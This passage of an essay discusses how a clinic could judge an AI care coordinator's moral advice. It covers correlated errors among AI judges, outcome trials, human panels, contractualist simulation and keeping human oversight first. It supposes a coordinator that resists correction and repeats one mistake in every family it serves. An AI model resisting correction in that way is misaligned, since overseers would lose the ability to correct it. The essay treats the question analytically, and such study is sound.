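Judge B is as likely to agree with judge A when A is wrong as when A is right, so its agreement is no evidence that A is right. Judge C's agreement is useful evidence because C disagrees mostly when A is wrong. If B and C disagree with A equally often, a reviewer who measured only the rate of disagreement would think they were equally good. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to know when A is wrong.

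Differences in values could easily be like B's. A model that gives loyalty a lot of weight will tend to disagree with one that doesn't about cases involving family, whichever model is right. If two such models disagree about the father, the reviewer learns that the verdict probably depends on how much loyalty should count, but she doesn't learn how much it should count. The disagreement is still useful to know about, and it may stop her from relying on either model.

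### Why the votes cannot reveal shared value errors

The reviewer can't estimate the size of the blind spot from the judges' votes. Another panel of five judges might have no blind spot. In 10% of cases, the answer is so obvious that all five get it right. In the rest, each judge independently errs 20% of the time, as before.

This panel would produce exactly as many 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes as the panel with the blind spot, but fewer than 0.1% of its unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with 25% for the other panel. Extra agreement can come from easy cases or from shared mistakes, and we can't tell which without knowing the right answers.

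All the studies of shared error avoid this problem by using something from outside the models: an answer key, human ratings, or a detail that everybody considers irrelevant. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then compared the models' ratings with their own. Models from different companies tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for models of average accuracy. Kim and colleagues treated their own ratings as the truth for this comparison but acknowledged that such ratings are subjective.

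A clinic could do the same with the father's case and others like it by asking a panel of doctors, patients and relatives for their verdicts, then calculating how often the coordinator and the critic both disagree with the panel. But this number would measure correlated value error only if the panel's verdicts were right, and checking them would raise the same problem of circularity.

### Where shared moral mistakes come from

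The reviewer can still ask how the two models got their values. If nearly everything that shaped the coordinator also shaped the critic, she has reason to expect shared mistakes, even though she can't count them.

Training text is probably the hardest common cause to avoid, since developers use much of the same writing. Fernandes and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training text explains the biases they found. They suggest that writing about non-binary people is often about equality and inclusion, while sentences addressed to "you" are often commands or rebukes. If most writing on medical ethics puts the patient's right to know above the family's wishes, models from every company may learn to do the same, and pairing models from different companies would not help.

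Human raters could also teach different models the same mistake. If raters at two companies prefer answers that sound balanced, both companies' models will learn to sound balanced even when one side is clearly right. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, especially among models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with later training making models more similar, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from raters. For disloyalty, Kirgis suggests another possible cause, which is that companies deliberately train models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty.

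A company may use the same written principles to train the coordinator and the critic. If those principles leave out obligations between parents and children, both models may overlook them, and the critic might even object when another model takes them into account. This cause is easier to deal with than the others, because people can read a published set of principles and look for what is missing. If someone notices the gap, the clinic could choose a critic trained on different principles or add the missing consideration to the critic's instructions.

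Finally, developers often train models on other models' output, which can spread mistakes between companies that share no raters or principles. Perplexity, for example, built the Decider from an open Qwen model, and Rao and Callison-Burch report that its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. That OpenAI model is closely related to one of the three language models whose errors matched the Decider's. The published records don't give the number of examples it labeled, so nobody can tell how much this contributed to the shared errors. A clinic that chose judges from Perplexity and OpenAI because they were separate companies would have missed this connection. It would need to ask each developer which models helped produce the training data, and might not get an answer, since the makers of Jev and of the three language models have not disclosed theirs.

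## Checks that do not depend on an AI's moral judgment

If a clinic can't find out how much its AI systems have in common, it can look for evidence that doesn't depend on an AI's moral judgment. It can follow up with families who took the coordinator's advice, test the coordinator on cases with agreed answers, and ask other people what they think, including those the decision affects. It can also limit what the coordinator may do, so that less depends on whether it is wise.

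### What happens to people who take the advice

In 2021 the philosopher Amber Riaz responded to McGrath's doubts by arguing that we can check moral experts by looking at the lives of the people they advise, as we check forecasters by looking at the weather. Suppose someone starts acting on an adviser's advice, nothing else important in her life changes, and things then get clearly better or worse. People who know her situation can often tell, from ordinary knowledge of how lives go, whether the advice was good. If most of an adviser's advice passes this test, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

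Onlookers need some moral judgment to do this, but Riaz thinks the judgment they need is elementary. Someone who could never have worked out how to save a friend's marriage may still see that it has become happier.

Riaz's examples are set in a traditional community where people know a lot about each other. A clinic knows much less about its patients, but an AI coordinator may advise thousands of families, far more than any village elder. If families who followed its advice about bad news kept falling out, while similar families who ignored it did not, the clinic would have good reason to distrust the coordinator, whatever anyone thought about whether withholding bad news is right in general.

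The father's case is much harder to check this way because other important things in his life are always changing. If he is miserable in October, the cause could be the silence, the cancer or the drugs. Some effects would also take years to appear. His son might learn only after the funeral that his own sister had known all along, and stop speaking to her.

A randomized trial can address confounding, but not delay. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had not improved any more than the control group's. The control group made it possible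 to separate the effect of the advice from that of a pleasant chat or a few weeks going by.

Three weeks is too short to judge most career advice, and the trial measured well-being only for the person who asked. Advice can help that person while harming someone else, so a coordinator that always took the daughter's side might still get excellent reviews from daughters. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized AI models, cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice from AI made people less willing to act for the good of others.

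The clinic could run its own trial of the two plans that survived the critic's objections: telling patients straight away, or first asking how much they want to discuss. If 30% of relatives regretted how the family handled the news under one plan and 20% under the other, the clinic would need about 290 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to measure other outcomes, which might favor different plans. If patients told straight away made more of their own treatment decisions, but patients asked first were less distressed, the trial would measure the trade-off without settling which plan was better.

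Outcomes therefore settle a contested case only when one option does at least as well on everything people care about. Even then, measuring happiness doesn't address the objection that the silence wronged the father, no matter how pleasant his summer was.

Hospital ethicists, who advise staff and families on such cases, have a similar problem. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that they can become real experts, but that their working conditions make expertise harder to acquire and to identify. It argues that a first step is to understand how those conditions affect the feedback ethicists get. A clinic would learn more by calling every family a year later than by closing the file, even if the families' answers were hard to interpret.

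### A record on settled cases

Testing the coordinator on cases where nearly everyone agrees is much quicker than waiting for outcomes. But as with AI judges, success on these cases is useful evidence only if it carries over to contested ones.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems. Forty judge both settled and contested cases well, 40 judge only settled cases well, and 20 judge both badly. A perfect test on settled cases eliminates the last 20. A system that passes has a 50% chance of judging contested cases well, up from 40%, and adding more settled cases to the test won't raise that figure. How much the test helps depends on how many systems judge only settled cases well, which the test can't measure.

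This group may be large. Models' training data includes the accepted answers to many familiar dilemmas. Kilov and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that standard test cases mention the morally relevant features and leave out most of the irrelevant detail found in real life, so a model can score well without having to identify what matters. More encouragingly, when Kilov and colleagues added distracting details to cases in 2026, models still identified nearly the same features, so that ability may carry over to messier cases.

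Moral skill in one subject may also fail to carry over to another. In their 2012 survey *Moral Expertise*, the philosophers Karen Jones and François Schroeter argue that such expertise usually has several strands and covers a limited domain. For example, someone with excellent judgment about quarrels between colleagues may have poor judgment about decisions involving a dying parent.

The clinic should therefore choose settled cases that closely resemble the contested one. In one, a daughter asks for silence so that her father won't change his will. In another, a patient with no decision to make has written that he never wants to hear a prognosis. Nearly everyone would refuse the daughter's request and respect the patient's wishes. A coordinator that got either case wrong would be unfit to handle the contested one. Getting both right would show that it responds to motives and stated wishes,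 but in the contested case the daughter's motive is good and nobody knows her father's wishes.

Settled answers can also change. In 1961, 90% of doctors answering an American questionnaire said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues later gave the same questionnaire to doctors at another hospital, and in their results, published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell patients. An AI system tested against medical opinion in 1961 would have scored well by withholding the diagnosis.

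This reversal suggests a more demanding test, in which a developer could train a system only on writing from before 1961 and see whether it found the reasons that later changed doctors' minds. Success would be better evidence of practical wisdom than any score on questions that were already settled when the training text was written. But few such reversals are available to test on, and the developer would have to assume that the later opinion was better.

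### Whether a novice can use the evidence at all

Goldman listed track records among five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between experts. In 2012 the philosopher Martin Hoffmann applied criteria of this kind to morality and concluded that none is suitable for identifying moral experts. He admitted that this seems implausible, since moral experts play an important part in public debate and on ethics committees, but he answered that such experts can still perform some tasks.

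Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the criteria fail novices in persistent disputes on any subject, because applying them takes expertise. For example, only someone who knows a field can tell whether its experts are independent enough for their agreement to count. Novices have a similar problem with track records. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The clinic may likewise be able to see that the coordinator delivered every message on time, but not whether it should have delivered them.

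Levy thinks people use these criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works if they started with good sources. Someone who started with bad sources, or who has no idea whom to trust, gets little help. He adds that when a track record is easy to read, the dispute seldom lasts. This seems right, and it explains why track records help least in contested ethical cases, which would probably not be contested if an adviser's successes were plain to everyone.

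Levy's argument is weaker against using settled cases to reject advisers. The reviewer needs no special expertise to reject a coordinator that helps a daughter protect her inheritance. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the person choosing can build on what both sides accept. Critics and debate also depend on choosing being easier than finding.

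### Panels of other people

The reviewer could also put the case to a panel of people. If each of 101 members is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A large panel therefore helps only if its members are right more than half the time, and in a contested case nobody can look up whether they are.

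The assumption that panel members judge independently is more plausible when the panel is diverse. Doctors who trained in the same decade may all overvalue disclosure, while a panel that also includes patients, relatives and immigrants from several countries is less likely to share one bias. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from people in the United States and Germany to study how the mix of raters affects the models that learn from them, and they report trade-offs between safety and inclusivity. The choice of panel members therefore influences the panel's verdict.

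AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the limits of human judges as a problem of design. It wants to find combinations of crowds, group discussion, debate and AI "thought partners" that lead to good outputs even though the individual judges are fallible. (On factual questions, as the debate experiments found, a simple majority vote helped more than discussion did.)

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgments enter at every stage of training and overseeing AI, and name five bottlenecks. People's judgments are biased and depend on context, their values are plural and contested, their attention is limited, their ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise is limited, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise.

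With more money, the clinic could ease some of these problems by hiring more people, giving them more time, and including an oncologist to check the medical claims. It could also vary the wording of the case to expose the effects of context. But where people disagree because they hold different values, a larger panel would only help the clinic measure the disagreement more precisely, not learn who is right. If a panel of 20 splits 12 to 8 in favor of telling the father, the true share in favor among people like them could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A panel of 2,000 with the same split would narrow that range to about 58% to 62%.

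Learning that people disagree is still somewhat useful. Bowkis and colleagues observe that most oversight methods rely on a single person being able to judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, and a split vote shows where relying on that is unsafe. The clinic might also have good reason to follow the majority because voting is a fair way to set a policy when people disagree, but that fairness is not evidence that the verdict is wise.

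### Objections from the people affected

The father knows a good deal about what matters to him, which a panel of strangers has to guess. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a discussion. He insisted that people should actually hold these discussions, because someone who imagines everyone's point of view may be projecting her own.

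Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from a similar ideal and ask what an AI system should do when it can't bring everyone together. Their version of contractualism looks for the agreement that people with different values would reach under fair conditions. Real bargaining comes closest to this ideal but is slow and takes many resources. The AI system can use fewer resources by simulating the bargain, and fewer still by applying a rule based on the results of earlier bargains.

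Levine and colleagues tested this method on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file that belongs to a colleague nobody can reach. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models instructed to follow rules did poorly on those, while models instructed to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right. But Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist solution. The result is therefore good evidence that models can apply the method, but it can't show that the method gives the right answers.

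Their mathematics makes it easier to see where moral judgment comes in. One of the scores they propose for an arrangement multiplies together each person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose telling the father this week is worth 6 to him and 2 to his daughter, and asking him first is worth 4 to each. The scores are 12 and 16, so asking first wins. But if telling him this week is worth 9 to him, it scores 18 and wins. A simulation has to estimate these numbers, whereas the father could say how much knowing matters to him.

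The starting point, meaning what happens if they don't all agree, matters even more than the numbers. If the clinic will stay silent unless everyone agrees to disclosure, the daughter loses from any disclosure and can block it, but if the doctor will tell the father unless everyone agrees on another plan, she has good reason to accept a gentler one. Choosing a starting point means deciding whether the news belongs to the father or to the family, which is most of what people disagree about in the case.

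If the father himself objects, "I would have wanted to know", he gives evidence about his wishes that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A simulated father says whatever the model expects him to say, so a model that undervalues his claim to know may also simulate a father who doesn't mind not knowing. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI debaters could represent the different people affected and submit the result to a human committee. The committee might catch an implausible bargain, but it would hear the father's views only through an AI debater.

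The clinic can test how accurate such simulations are without making any moral judgment. It could ask a few hundred patients how much they want to know about their health, have the model predict each answer from the patient's records, and count the matches. If the model were no more accurate than patients' children, the clinic would have little reason to prefer its simulated father to the daughter's opinion.

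Real agreement also has limits. The father can't object to a silence he doesn't know about. The daughter may be paying for his care, which would make it harder for him to speak freely. Levine and colleagues count an agreement only if it is free from deception, manipulation and coercion, so somebody has to judge whether this one is. His son may be abroad and hard to reach, and in other cases the people affected are infants or not yet born.

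The clinic can avoid part of the problem by asking every new patient how much he wants to know and whom else it may tell. Because healthy patients are asked too, the question reveals nothing about his health. This comes too late for the father in this case, and some patients will change their minds when they fall ill. But for most later patients, the coordinator would be following the patient's instructions, and the reviewer would have far less to judge.

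### Arrangements that need less recognition of wisdom

Developers can apply the same idea to the AI itself by asking how it should behave while nobody knows whether it is wise. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety before its own ethics when the two conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Claude may still argue, and it may refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it.

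This ordering makes sense even for people who can't recognize a wise model, although it requires some estimates. Suppose the coordinator and the reviewer disagree about 100 cases, and the coordinator is right in 70 of them. If the reviewer always has the last word, she makes 70 mistakes, whereas the coordinator would have made 30. Giving her the last word is still better if each of the coordinator's mistakes does, on average, more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as each of hers. That could well be true, since a coordinator that resists correction can repeat one mistake in every family it serves.

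If the coordinator were right in 99 of the 100 cases, its one mistake would have to do 99 times as much harm. So the better the model's judgment becomes, the more is lost by keeping the ordering, and people who wanted to relax it would need evidence that the model's judgment had improved. The ordering postpones the recognition circle, but they would face it again when deciding how much freedom to give the model.

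An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues for going further and building AI systems that are smart but not yet wise, partly because people can test many kinds of intelligence against known answers. A coordinator that was smart but not wise could find the chemotherapy deadline, estimate the father's chances with and without treatment, and list everyone the news affects. The clinic could check all of this and leave the moral judgment to people. They might also be less tempted to defer to a system that offered no moral advice.

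In practice, intelligence and wisdom are hard to separate. A system that sends ethical questions to people has to recognize them first, and that takes moral sensitivity. Suppose the system handles 5,000 messages a day, and 2% of them raise an ethical question. If it misses a tenth of those, ten a day get no human review. Reviewing the other 90 would take 22.5 hours of staff time at fifteen minutes each, and tired reviewers may start approving whatever they see. The reviewers also still doubt their own wisdom, and the system doesn't help them with that.

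Under either arrangement, people may overrule a system that was right. Suppose the coordinator has practical wisdom and sees that the father would want to decide about chemotherapy himself. The reviewer sides with the daughter, and after hearing the coordinator's objection, she overrules it. Once the three weeks have passed, the father has lost a choice that mattered to him, and perhaps nobody will ever find out that the coordinator was right.

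The clinic can make this less likely by letting the coordinator take an urgent objection to a second person, such as the father's doctor. It can also record when people overrule the coordinator. If patients who later learned the truth usually said they would have preferred the coordinator's plan, their answers would give the clinic some reason to let it have more say.
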